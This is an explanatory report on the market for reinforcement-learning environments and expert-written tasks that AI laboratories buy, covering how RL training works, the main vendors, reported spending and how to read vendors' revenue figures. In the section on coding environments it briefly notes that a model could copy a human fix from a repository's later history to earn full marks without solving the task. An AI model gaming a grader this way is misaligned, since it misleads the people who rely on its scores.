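# How AI laboratories buy reinforcement-learning environments and expert task data: what the reporting shows

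## What the laboratories buy and why

An AI laboratory is a company that trains large AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Moonshot and Z.ai are among the Chinese ones. Laboratories collect much of their training material from the web or produce it themselves, and they buy the rest from outside vendors. Since about 2024, vendors have sold them two goods that often come together: tasks that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists are paid to write and grade, and simulated workplaces where a model can practise such tasks. For one elaborate simulation, the vendor Turing invented a pillow manufacturer, Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, internal emails, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a summary of reporting by The Atlantic. Another simulation, of a wrongful-death suit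 against an assisted-living facility, has more than 100 fictional documents, including a death certificate.

AI laboratories buy environments and expert task data for reinforcement learning (RL), and how this training method works explains why they would pay for an imaginary pillow company.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. Barber and Denain describe the procedure in an interview study published in early 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI. The laboratory gives the model a task and a set of actions it may take. The model attempts the task, usually many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, typically automatic, scores every rollout. The training algorithm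 then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the behaviour in the high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the process repeats with the next task.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, or rollouts, at one task and two of them pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, compares attempts at the same task, in its simplest form by subtracting the group's average from each score. The two successes then get 0.75 each and the six failures get -0.25, and the update moves the model towards the successes and away from the failures. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the step. A task is therefore useful only while the model solves it some of the time. This is why vendors calibrate difficulty so carefully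 and why laboratories have to keep buying tasks as their models improve.

### Environment, task, grader, rubric

The environment is the software in which the model acts. It includes the actions the model can take and the files, programs and data that determine what those actions do. A task is an instruction together with a grader. Two of Barber and Denain's examples show the difference between an environment and a task.

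The simplest kind of coding environment contains a code repository, frozen at a point in its history when some of its tests fail, along with an operating system and tools to edit and run the code. Vendors often deliver these as a container, a self-contained package that runs the same way on any machine. The instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader is a program that runs the tests and checks that they pass. But if the container also includes the repository's later history, a model can look up a human programmer's fix and get full marks without solving the problem.

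The other example is a copy of Airbnb, a simulated website with realistic listings, prices and filters. The model receives a structured description of each page and responds with clicks and typed text. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for particular dates, and the grader checks the final answer. A copy works better than the live site for this because its builder controls the listings and so knows which answer is right.

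The two also differ in how many tasks they support. A copied application can support hundreds, whereas a coding environment more often has just one, because setting up another repository is cheap. Most mathematics problems need no environment at all. People in the trade use "environment" loosely, and some mean a single container with its one task while others mean a whole collection. In older RL terminology, the environment also included the scoring, and a task was only a starting state.

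Neither example needs a rubric, because a program can check the result. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) describes a laboratory that wants its model to make better PowerPoint decks and orders a copy of PowerPoint from a vendor. No program can check whether a deck is good, so the vendor might hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for which each deck earns or loses credit. Another language model can then use the rubric to score decks during training.

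Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, described a legal example of this kind in a 2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a project they worked on and outline the messages, emails and files that a real matter would produce. Language models help fill in the outline. Mercor loads the result into copies of Google's office programs and gives the model a question. In his example, the model must compare the maximum liability of two fictional companies under an oil statute. The lawyers' rubric lists what an accurate answer must contain. Most of the spending on expertise here goes into the scenario and the grading, and comparatively little into the software.

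### Three uses for one purchase

A laboratory can use an environment and its tasks for RL, supervised training or benchmarking. For supervised training, it keeps the rollouts that solved the task and trains a model to reproduce them. For benchmarking, it runs a model on the tasks and records how many the model solves, without changing the weights.

RL is the main use by a wide margin, if the sellers are right. An employee of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that customers ask for environments for RL "perhaps 10-20x more" often than for benchmarking. This is one seller's rough impression of its own orders, and it counts requests rather than spending, so it is not a reliable estimate for the whole market. The ratio also leaves out supervised training, and sellers may not know that figure. When asked how customers divided their use between training on successful examples and RL,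 one founder said that would be hard to answer.

Supervised training needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas RL needs several that differ enough in score to give a signal. Supervised training also suits work in which a good attempt is easy to get but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder in the study said that laboratories behind the leaders lean towards it because large-scale RL is difficult to set up. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that laboratories keep the records of earlier RL runs to use in other stages of training, and that they reuse copied websites for later models. An environment bought for one model can therefore supply training data for later ones.

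### From crowd workers to specialists

Laboratories were paying people to produce training data well before they bought copies of office applications. Foody said at the Sequoia Capital event that the trade began around 2020 with crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of workers wrote sample answers for a model to imitate or picked the best of several responses. He said demand shifted "heading into 2024" towards software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Mercor's first big project was for deep research, a kind of AI agent that searches the web and compiles a report. The experts only had to write rubrics for that project, because web search was the only tool the agent used. Copies of office applications followed in 2025.

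Foody sells expert labour and has an interest in presenting the shift as inevitable, but others describe the same shift. Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained with RL on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Chetan Rane, head of product at Scale AI, an older data company, said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026).

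Kourabi and Patel observe that pre-training could draw on the whole internet, but no comparable stock of RL tasks exists, and people have to construct most of them from scratch. A web page on tax law contains the rules, but a task in tax preparation also needs a client's receipts, an instruction to prepare the return and a dependable way to tell a correct return from a nearly correct one.

Public code comes closest to an exception, because programmers often publish a fix along with tests that confirm it. Even so, SWE-rebench, a set of coding tasks assembled automatically from public repositories, started from about 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5 per cent. Code was attractive because compilers and tests already existed to grade it, while nothing similar existed for a legal memo. The investment firm Wing VC argues in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*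 that coding and computer use were the first fields to adopt environments on a large scale because both have economic value, leave detailed machine-readable records and allow fairly clean checking.

Laboratories need specialists because a crowd worker can say which of two paragraphs reads better but will not notice that a contract summary has missed a liability. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody says that a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them right and half wrong, which is too much noise for training. The grader has to draw on knowledge that the model lacks. He allows exceptions for mathematics, some coding, parts of cybersecurity (where an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other), and weak models, which can learn from tasks that a stronger model writes.

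The argument holds only if experts stay ahead of the models in their field and if checking work is no easier for a model than producing it. Kourabi and Patel are more hopeful about automation. They see significant promise in the LLM Data Company's method of having models write rubrics, but they found in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics and that laboratories concentrated on human-made data.

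Models now generate the answers themselves, but people still do much of the work of setting the problems and deciding what counts as success. That work takes fewer people per example, and they need much more knowledge. Investors sometimes leave these people out when they describe the change. Marco Mascorro, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Fortune (2026) that models now learn by interaction "instead of depending primarily on human-annotated data". He was speaking about Deeptune, an environment startup in which his firm had invested, and his statement is accurate about how the answers are produced.

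### Who supplies the work

The oldest suppliers are labour marketplaces and data companies, among them Scale, Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake. Kourabi and Patel write that several began as job-matching or automated-interview services and found that connecting experts with laboratories was worth more. The experts design tasks, write reference solutions, specify how to score an attempt and sometimes grade the output. These companies now sell finished environments too, but their advantage is staffing. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning that a marketplace can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire people for it.

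Reports differ on how much the laboratories still use Scale. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Meta had mostly absorbed the company and that several laboratories had largely stopped using it to avoid showing Meta which data they wanted. Seven weeks later, Kantrowitz still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple among the companies Scale helped. Both accounts may be right if DeepMind kept some work with Scale while other laboratories left.

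Environment startups are newer and far smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering. Fleet is among the startups that copy larger workplace systems like Slack or Salesforce. Halluminate, a San Francisco company with nine staff, builds simulations of financial work, according to Inc. Russia. It has published a test of 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals. Deeptune's product was described to Fortune as "flight simulators" for AI. The company raised $43 million in March 2026 and agreed four months later to sell itself to Mercor, according to Inc. Russia. The boundary between environment startups and marketplaces is already weak, since Mercor is buying an environment maker and the other marketplaces are building their own environments.

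Laboratories also do the work themselves. OpenAI was building its own human-data team in January 2026 and xAI has recruited "AI tutors" since its launch, according to Kourabi and Patel. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" in recent months. A laboratory that works in-house avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. It may also have better experts than the vendor in a field such as AI research. Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains models for it, can turn its users' activity into tasks.

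The remaining suppliers are software companies that know their own products. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, a maker of biology software, and between OpenAI and both Shopify and Stripe. They think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but say they do not know the details. Other companies resist AI agents. Amazon, for example, has blocked most of them from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent. This gives a laboratory that wants to train on online shopping more reason to order a copy of a shopping site.

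### Where the information comes from

Buyers and sellers in this market rarely publish their terms. Much of what outsiders know about spending originated with journalists citing unnamed people, as in The Information's September 2025 report on Anthropic's plans for environments, which later writers constantly repeat. A careful outlet's report is good evidence that a discussion took place but weaker evidence of a purchase, because companies discuss budgets that they never spend, and readers cannot tell whether the source was present or stood to benefit from the reported number.

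Anonymous interviews have similar limits but a broader scope. For their study, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, at environment startups, leading laboratories and "neolabs", the newer and smaller companies that train models. Four other people only checked the findings for plausibility. The study is the best independent source on how the trade works day to day, and where founders and researchers separately gave the same range, their agreement makes it more credible. However, the sample is small, and the article does not explain how the interviewees were chosen or how many came from each side of the market. It also appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI labels as more opinionated and informal than its other work. The study can support claims about typical prices or common complaints, but not about market shares.

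Analysts' estimates are harder to weigh because they mix knowledge with inference. Kourabi and Patel state as fact that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, but they only "believe" that it uses fewer vendors than Anthropic, and their wording doesn't show what that belief is based on. Some analysts also have money at stake. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wing, whose market analysis presents environments as a major opportunity, is an investor in the environment maker Bespoke Labs. Some forecasts also measure something other than what laboratories pay vendors. The figure in Fortune of $11.6 billion for 2025, rising to more than $90 billion by 2034, comes from ResearchAndMarkets and covers the whole reinforcement-learning market, including tools.

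Vendors have first-hand knowledge of their business, and their published samples give the clearest view of what they sell, but their figures need careful reading. In the interview with Kantrowitz in February 2026, Scale said RL made up more than half of its training work. According to Inc. Russia, the company also said that month that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments. Both figures can be true, because the first covers RL work in general, and plenty of that needs no simulated environment. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the five big American laboratories with closed models are paying customers. Inc. Russia attributes this claim only to Wu, who made it when his company was announcing new investment.

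ChinaTalk gained access to data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and an anonymous source at a Chinese laboratory separately said that the laboratory bought from Mercor. These two independent sources make it hard to doubt that Mercor sells to Chinese laboratories, but they do not show how large the trade is, because whoever passes on records chooses which ones to share.

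Legal disclosures carry the most weight, because a company is liable for false statements in them. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it filed a prospectus, which American law requires before such a sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, citing the prospectus, that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that most of that went on training, research and internal use. Readers can compare rumoured purchases of training data with totals like these, but the totals cannot confirm what one vendor charged for one environment. Court papers that reproduce a contract can provide better evidence of such prices, but a complaint on its own is one party's allegation.

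## What the laboratories are reported to spend

Anthropic reportedly considered spending $1 billion on RL environments in a single year, a figure that recurs in accounts of this market. It comes from The Information, a subscription news site, whose September 2025 article *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* describes how laboratories teach models to use office software such as Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's support desk and Cerner's health records. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* repeated the figure that month, saying that leaders at Anthropic "have discussed spending more than $1 billion" over the next year. Barber and Denain also described the spending as under discussion when they cited the report a few months later.

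Discussing a sum does not commit a company to spending it. Before paying a vendor, the company has to approve a budget, find suppliers, sign contracts and accept the work, and the sum can shrink at each step. "Discussed" could describe a finished plan or one executive's proposal. It is also unclear whether the figure for spending on environments covers only vendors' invoices or also includes the salaries of Anthropic's own engineers and the cost of running the software.

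The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments* credited it to TechCrunch, which was repeating The Information. The article still described a discussion, but its headline implied that the spending had begun. In October 2025 ForkLog, which mainly covers cryptocurrency, wrote that according to rumours Anthropic might allocate "up to $1 billion" to building and operating virtual applications. ForkLog was more cautious about the source, but it changed "more than" a billion to "up to" a billion.

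The year ended in September 2026, and no public report gives the amount Anthropic actually spent. It may have spent less than the full amount if laboratories had trouble finding enough good work to buy. A founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the founder's company's revenue. In January 2026, the newsletter writer seanzcai wrote in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that buyers were willing to pay for more data than was available. Both have a commercial interest in describing demand as strong, since the founder sells tasks and seanzcai offers to evaluate and advise data companies.

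### A much smaller estimate

In January 2026, Wing VC published a far lower estimate of Anthropic's spending, "tens of millions annually". The estimate covers contracts that Anthropic signed in 2025 for RL environments from vendors that focus on coding and computer use. It therefore excludes environments that Anthropic builds itself, and probably most of what Anthropic pays for expert work in fields such as law and medicine. Wing expected the spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, that growth would bring the total to between $60 million and $450 million, still well below $1 billion.

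Wing invests in the field, so it has a reason to present the market as large. That makes its low figure for 2025 more credible than its forecast of rapid growth. Wing does not explain how it arrived at either number, though a venture firm that meets many of these startups would have had the chance to ask about their contracts.

Contract sizes described by others in the trade allow a rough check on the reported spending. Barber and Denain report that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at a smaller laboratory had seen some of $300,000 to $500,000. Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. Twelve vendors would cost $48 million a year at $1 million a quarter each, which matches Wing's estimate, and $240 million a year at $5 million a quarter each. To reach $1 billion a year, Anthropic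 would need to pay each of the twelve about $21 million a quarter, and most of these companies had fewer than 20 employees.

Both figures can be right if the billion included spending that Wing did not count, such as in-house work or contracts with the large labour marketplaces. Those marketplaces handle far bigger sums. According to financial documents seen by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that make AI models. This is the closest thing to a public record of actual spending, though it does not show how much any one laboratory paid.

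### OpenAI's budget, and the missing figures for the others

The reported figures for OpenAI are larger and cover more. ForkLog wrote in October 2025 that the company planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments that year, and that the figure would reach $8 billion by 2030. That implies growth of about 52 per cent a year. These are plans, and the 2030 figure depends on guesses about which training methods will still be in use.

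The 2025 figure of $1 billion for experts and environments is plausible given OpenAI's total costs. The company's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the accounts show costs of $34 billion, so $1 billion would have been about 3 per cent of the total. The headline figures do not list spending on data separately, so they cannot confirm that OpenAI spent the $1 billion.

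Wing says that OpenAI had signed several seven-figure contracts for environments and human data, and that its total spending was hard to isolate. Several contracts of that size would total far less than a billion dollars, but Wing was giving examples it knew about. The copied websites that OpenAI has reportedly bought would not account for much of the budget either. Kourabi and Patel put the usual price at about $20,000 each, so even 500 would cost $10 million, or 1 per cent of a billion dollars. If the billion-dollar figure is roughly right, most of the money probably went to people and to more elaborate environments.

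There are no comparable figures for Google, Meta or xAI. Kourabi and Patel describe how Google DeepMind buys and how xAI recruits, but do not estimate what either spends. Meta's spending is even harder to measure because it has mostly absorbed Scale AI, and work done there may not appear as an ordinary purchase from a vendor.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. According to its cover, the information in this preliminary prospectus is incomplete and may change. OpenAI has no public equivalent. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI filed confidentially, and Hindustan Times reports that it has since delayed its listing to 2027.

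Commentary on Anthropic's filing has focused on compute. Tom's Hardware divides the company's costs into three main groups: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It describes research and development as mostly compute and does not list purchased data separately. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from the filing. They include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, but none concerns purchased data.

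The published totals set an upper limit on what Anthropic could have paid for data. Adding the operating loss to revenue gives operating costs, and subtracting compute leaves spending on everything else, including staff, marketing, reseller commissions and any purchased data. The table applies this calculation to the figures from Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times, assuming the whole compute bill counts as an operating cost.

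| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| Operating costs (revenue plus loss) | 3.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| Half of a $1 billion annual budget | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Anthropic spent only about $0.9 billion on everything except computing in the first half of 2025, shortly before the reported discussion. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would have used more than half of that, and the company also had to pay its staff. It was therefore almost certainly spending much less on environments at the time, and the plan under discussion would have been a steep increase.

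A year later, the limit is too high to determine spending on environments. The $8 billion for everything else could include $500 million for environments, or much less. Anthropic could afford the $500 million, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion.

### How each laboratory buys

Kourabi and Patel's article from January 2026 gives the fullest public account of how the laboratories choose vendors. The two analysts present much of it as their own belief, and buying habits may have changed since.

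They describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that is often a new environment company's first customer. It gives startups exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on how to build environments. They think Anthropic wants many competing vendors so that at least some kinds of environment become a commodity and get cheaper. A lively market also attracts venture capital, which can subsidise the vendors' prices. If it does, Anthropic's spending understates what its environments cost to make.

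Managing a dozen or more small suppliers also takes work. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic handles this by requiring vendors in most fields to build on particular sandbox frameworks, the software that keeps a model's actions contained. They also believe it has set up a platform for working with vendors. Coding remained central to Anthropic's purchases in early 2026. Computer use had been a priority for some time, and biology was a growing area.

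Kourabi and Patel think OpenAI buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall. They attribute the higher spending to the number of projects OpenAI runs in parallel. ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users, relied heavily on copies of websites. A model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad needed large amounts of mathematics and code. The consumer chatbot draws on all of these programmes, as well as data about how it should behave. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI had built its flagship models on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, for about 18 months. Any improvement in that period had to come from later stages of training, which depend more on purchased tasks.

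Wing, by contrast, calls Anthropic the largest single buyer. The two rankings are compatible because Wing compared only purchases of coding and computer-use environments, while Kourabi and Patel compared all data spending. A laboratory could buy the most of these environments and still spend less on data overall than a rival that hires more doctors and lawyers.

Kourabi and Patel say that purchases at Google DeepMind are driven by individual researchers and teams, who have mainly wanted coding and computer-use environments, especially for machine-learning tasks. Google also has less need to buy replicas of office software, because it owns Docs, Sheets, Drive and Maps and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel expect Google to train its Gemini models on that behaviour eventually, once it has dealt with the internal politics. They also think Google used a smaller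 share of its computing for post-training, the stages after pre-training, than other laboratories did. This would reduce its demand for tasks, although Kourabi and Patel don't make that connection.

Researchers seem to control purchasing at other laboratories too. According to seanzcai, many laboratories leave data budgets to their researchers, whose preferences differ between companies and sometimes between teams. Some researchers, most noticeably at OpenAI in January 2026, treated data purchases as small research projects and let vendors persuade them about what to try. Other buyers knew exactly what they wanted. Reliable totals may be scarce partly because purchasing is spread across teams, so a vendor or researcher who talks to a journalist may know about only one team's purchases.

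seanzcai's account of Anthropic differs somewhat from Kourabi and Patel's. It agrees that Anthropic seeks exclusivity when a vendor comes up with a new kind of environment, but says that the company otherwise prefers "raw data". Raw data here means detailed records of how people do their jobs, which the laboratory can turn into tasks itself. The essay describes a similar shift at many of the top laboratories and blames the poor quality of environments from newer vendors. Some laboratories already had their own environments and wanted vendors only to fill them with material. seanzcai considers records of real work better than work that vendors stage with hired experts, so this claim about the market also supports the essay's sales argument. It does fit with a complaint that a laboratory researcher made to Barber and Denain about vendors selling buggy copies of websites that were useless for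 training.

### Bringing the work in-house

Laboratories have reasons to build their own data teams, including cost, secrecy and in-house expertise. Secrecy matters most for tasks that train models to do AI research, since ordering them from an outside company would reveal what the laboratory is working on. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI is building its human-data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. They expect OpenAI to collect more data for the same money as the team grows. OpenAI already had an internal platform, Feather, for processing contractors' work. Other laboratories are also building teams, and Barber and Denain point to job advertisements from Anthropic and xAI for people to build environments.

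But an in-house team has drawbacks. seanzcai writes that a separate human-data team puts another layer between the researchers who need the data and the vendors who make it, and sees this as a major reason why many laboratories leave the budget with researchers. An in-house team also staffs projects more slowly than the marketplaces do. Mercor's business volume in 2026 suggests that laboratories kept using outside suppliers as they added internal teams.

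The shift to direct hiring makes spending figures harder to compare. When a laboratory hires a tax accountant directly, the cost counts as payroll instead of vendor revenue, even if the accountant writes the same tasks. A laboratory's total data budget can therefore grow while its payments to vendors fall. OpenAI's projected $8 billion for 2030 could include a large amount that does not go to vendors.

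### Data spending compared with computing

By every available estimate, laboratories spend far more on computing than on data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That implies about $9.5 billion in 2025, so the reported $1 billion for experts and environments would have been a little over a tenth of computing spending. If OpenAI's data budget grew by the same percentage each year to reach $8 billion in 2030, it would be about $1.5 billion in 2026, or 8 per cent of the projected computing cost.

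The $19 billion is still a projection, but Anthropic's prospectus now allows a comparison with actual spending. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six months of a $1 billion annual budget for environments would equal about 8 per cent of that. Six months at $450 million a year, the top of the range implied by Wing's forecast, would equal less than 4 per cent.

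These shares depend heavily on the period used. For the first half of 2025, Tom's Hardware puts the same computing costs at $1.2 billion or more, so $500 million would have equalled up to 42 per cent of them. A billion dollars a year was a very large sum for Anthropic when its leaders reportedly discussed it, but by mid-2026 it would have been a fairly small part of its research costs.

Future computing costs are larger still. OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion to train and run its models through 2028, according to Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are not directly comparable with the research figures. Still, data budgets would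 have to grow very quickly to keep their present share of spending.

The gap is much narrower for a single task. Mechanize, which sells software-engineering environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it uses in RL. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A laboratory that buys a faulty $200 task to save money could therefore waste twelve times its price on computing. Mechanize benefits from this argument, which gives buyers a reason to pay for better tasks. The comparison also assumes that nobody notices the fault until training on the task is complete, but a short trial run could catch many bad tasks much sooner.

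## What the vendors earn and what their revenue figures measure

Most of what a vendor earns comes from laboratories, so vendors' sales are another way to estimate the laboratories' spending. The reported sales are large and have grown fast. Mercor's annual rate of sales rose from about $1 million in 2024 to a claimed $3 billion in November 2026. But "revenue" has several meanings in this trade, and adding up the headline figures gives a total well above what the laboratories paid in any one year.

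Two conventions cause most of the confusion about vendors' revenue. One is the run rate, often called annualised revenue or ARR, which scales revenue from a recent period to a full year. The Information explains that startups typically multiply the past month by 12. ARR originally stood for annual recurring revenue and described software subscriptions, which renew unless the customer cancels. Expert work doesn't renew that way. Kourabi and Patel write that contracts for it typically last at least a quarter, after which the vendor needs a new order. The other convention is gross revenue, which counts everything customers pay, including the share the vendor passes on to its experts.

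### Scale AI before and after Meta

Scale AI launched in 2016 and first grew by labelling data for self-driving cars. By 2023, companies that train language models were driving its sales. Estimates of its 2024 revenue differ by more than $600 million. Verdict, summarising a Reuters report, gives $870 million. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $950 million on its page about Scale but $1.5 billion on another page, *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*. Kourabi and Patel put the figure "north of $1.4B", but the accompanying chart credits Sacra as well as their own firm, so their estimate may not be independent of Sacra's.

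The lower figures fit better with what else is known about that year. Weinberg, in *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*, reported sales of almost $400 million for what appears to be the first half of 2024. At the end of August, according to Sacra, Scale reported a run rate of "nearly $1B". Six months at that rate would add about $500 million, bringing the year's total to roughly $900 million. To reach $1.4 billion, Scale would have needed sales of $1 billion in the second half, or twice its August rate. The higher estimates could be run rates from the end of the year, though neither source labels them that way. Sacra's page on Scale also mixes the two measures. Its 25 per cent growth rate for 2024 compares $950 million with a 2023 figure of $760 million, which it describes as ARR.

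In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale. The price was $14.3 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025) and $14.1 billion according to heise online's *After Meta entry*. Either price values Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its earlier $14 billion valuation. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other senior staff.

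Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company after the Meta deal, according to five people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). One of them said Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025. It had spent about $150 million in 2024, which would be 17 per cent of Scale's revenue if the $870 million figure is right.

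Meta's stake in Scale threatened to expose its rivals' orders and also their private datasets and unreleased products, which data vendors often see. Storyboard18, also drawing on Reuters, reports that technology companies feared Meta would learn their research priorities and plans.

Some customers' departures from Scale were not reactions to its deal with Meta. heise online reports that Microsoft was considering leaving in June 2025 but that OpenAI had apparently decided to leave several months earlier. Sacra says OpenAI wound down its work with Scale soon after the deal. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI took months to act on its decision, but in that case the deal can't have prompted the decision. Kourabi and Patel also think business was already moving to rivals such as Surge. Sacra adds that buyers can change suppliers quickly because vendors do similar work, so a vendor's independence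 became a selling point.

Scale still does business with laboratories. Scale AI's page for a July 2026 research conference, *Scale at ICML 2026* (2026), claims that 90 per cent of the world's leading builders of generative models are "powered by Scale". This advertising claim doesn't define "leading", and it could count a company that bought one small evaluation the same as one that spent $100 million.

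Scale AI said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data training projects involve environments. The figure shows where demand was heading, but it counts projects rather than dollars, and converting it to an amount of money would require knowing how large those projects were. It also leaves out older projects that were still running, and a project that involves an environment may spend most of its budget on experts.

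### Surge and Mercor

Surge AI has published less about itself than its competitors have. SiliconANGLE wrote in September 2025 that Surge's revenue had reportedly topped $1 billion in 2024, and other press reports put the figure at $1.2 billion. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel believed that Surge's ARR was "closer to $1B". At least one of these estimates is probably wrong, because together they would mean that Surge stood still or shrank in a year when Scale's customers were looking for a new supplier. The newest figure is a Forbes estimate, reported by NDTV (2026), that the company is worth approximately $24 billion, up from the $15 billion valuation at which Surge was reportedly trying to raise money in September 2025.

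Mercor's growth is much better documented. The company started in 2023 by matching freelance programmers in India with American employers. Foody, its chief executive, said in early 2025 that its run rate had grown from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months. By September 2025 it was above $450 million, according to SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch. It passed $1 billion in early 2026 and $2 billion that summer. Foody said in November, according to NDTV, that the company had recorded $250 million in gross sales in its latest month. The $3 billion figure is that amount multiplied by 12.

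According to financial documents seen by The Information, Mercor's gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 was 70 per cent more than it took in during all of 2025, which puts its 2025 sales at about $361 million. That is less than the run rate of more than $450 million it had reached by September 2025, because sales in the early months of the year were much smaller. The same will be true of 2026. Mercor averaged about $102 million a month in the first half, so even if it averaged $200 million a month in the second half, its sales for the year would be about $1.8 billion, far below $3 billion.

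A run rate based on one month is also less reliable when a few customers place most of the orders. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two newer laboratories, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Any of them could leave as abruptly as Google left Scale. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach in spring 2026. Foody says that Mercor now has more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year earlier, and that other businesses have begun to train their own models. In the first half of the year, customers that do not make AI models accounted for only about $55 million.

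Investors valued Mercor at $2 billion in early 2025 and at $10 billion that October. In November 2026 the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, 2026). Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the round included an employee tender, in which staff sell some of their shares, so part of the $750 million may have gone to employees rather than to the company.

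Mercor agreed to buy the environment maker Deeptune in July. Foody writes that Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise professional work. Mercor already had the experts, and the purchase gave it the software for their tasks. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out a possible conflict of interest, because Foody ran Mercor and held a stake in Deeptune as an early personal investor.

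Buyers and sellers also overlap elsewhere in this market. Nvidia is both a customer of Mercor and an investor in it. Dina reports that people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Bespoke Labs. Báo Mới's *Chàng trai Mỹ gốc Iran sở hữu startup AI 4 tỷ USD* (2026), which relays Forbes, reports that two AI laboratories that buy from micro1, a competitor of Mercor, joined micro1's latest funding round. Such investors know the product well, which gives their judgement some weight. But a laboratory can also gain from keeping an independent supplier in business, whatever the shares return, so a valuation that customers helped to set is weaker evidence of what a vendor is worth.

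### Gross and net revenue

A marketplace that bills a laboratory $100 for an hour of a doctor's time may pay the doctor $65 and keep $35. Its gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $35. In general:

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − share paid to contractors)

micro1 provides a worked case. The company began by using AI to interview job applicants, and moved into training data after a data-labelling company asked it to recruit hundreds of engineers. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report from August 2026, gives its gross run rate as $500 million and its net run rate as $150 million to $200 million. If contractors receive 70 per cent, micro1 keeps 30 per cent of $500 million, or $150 million. If they receive 60 per cent, it keeps 40 per cent, or $200 million.

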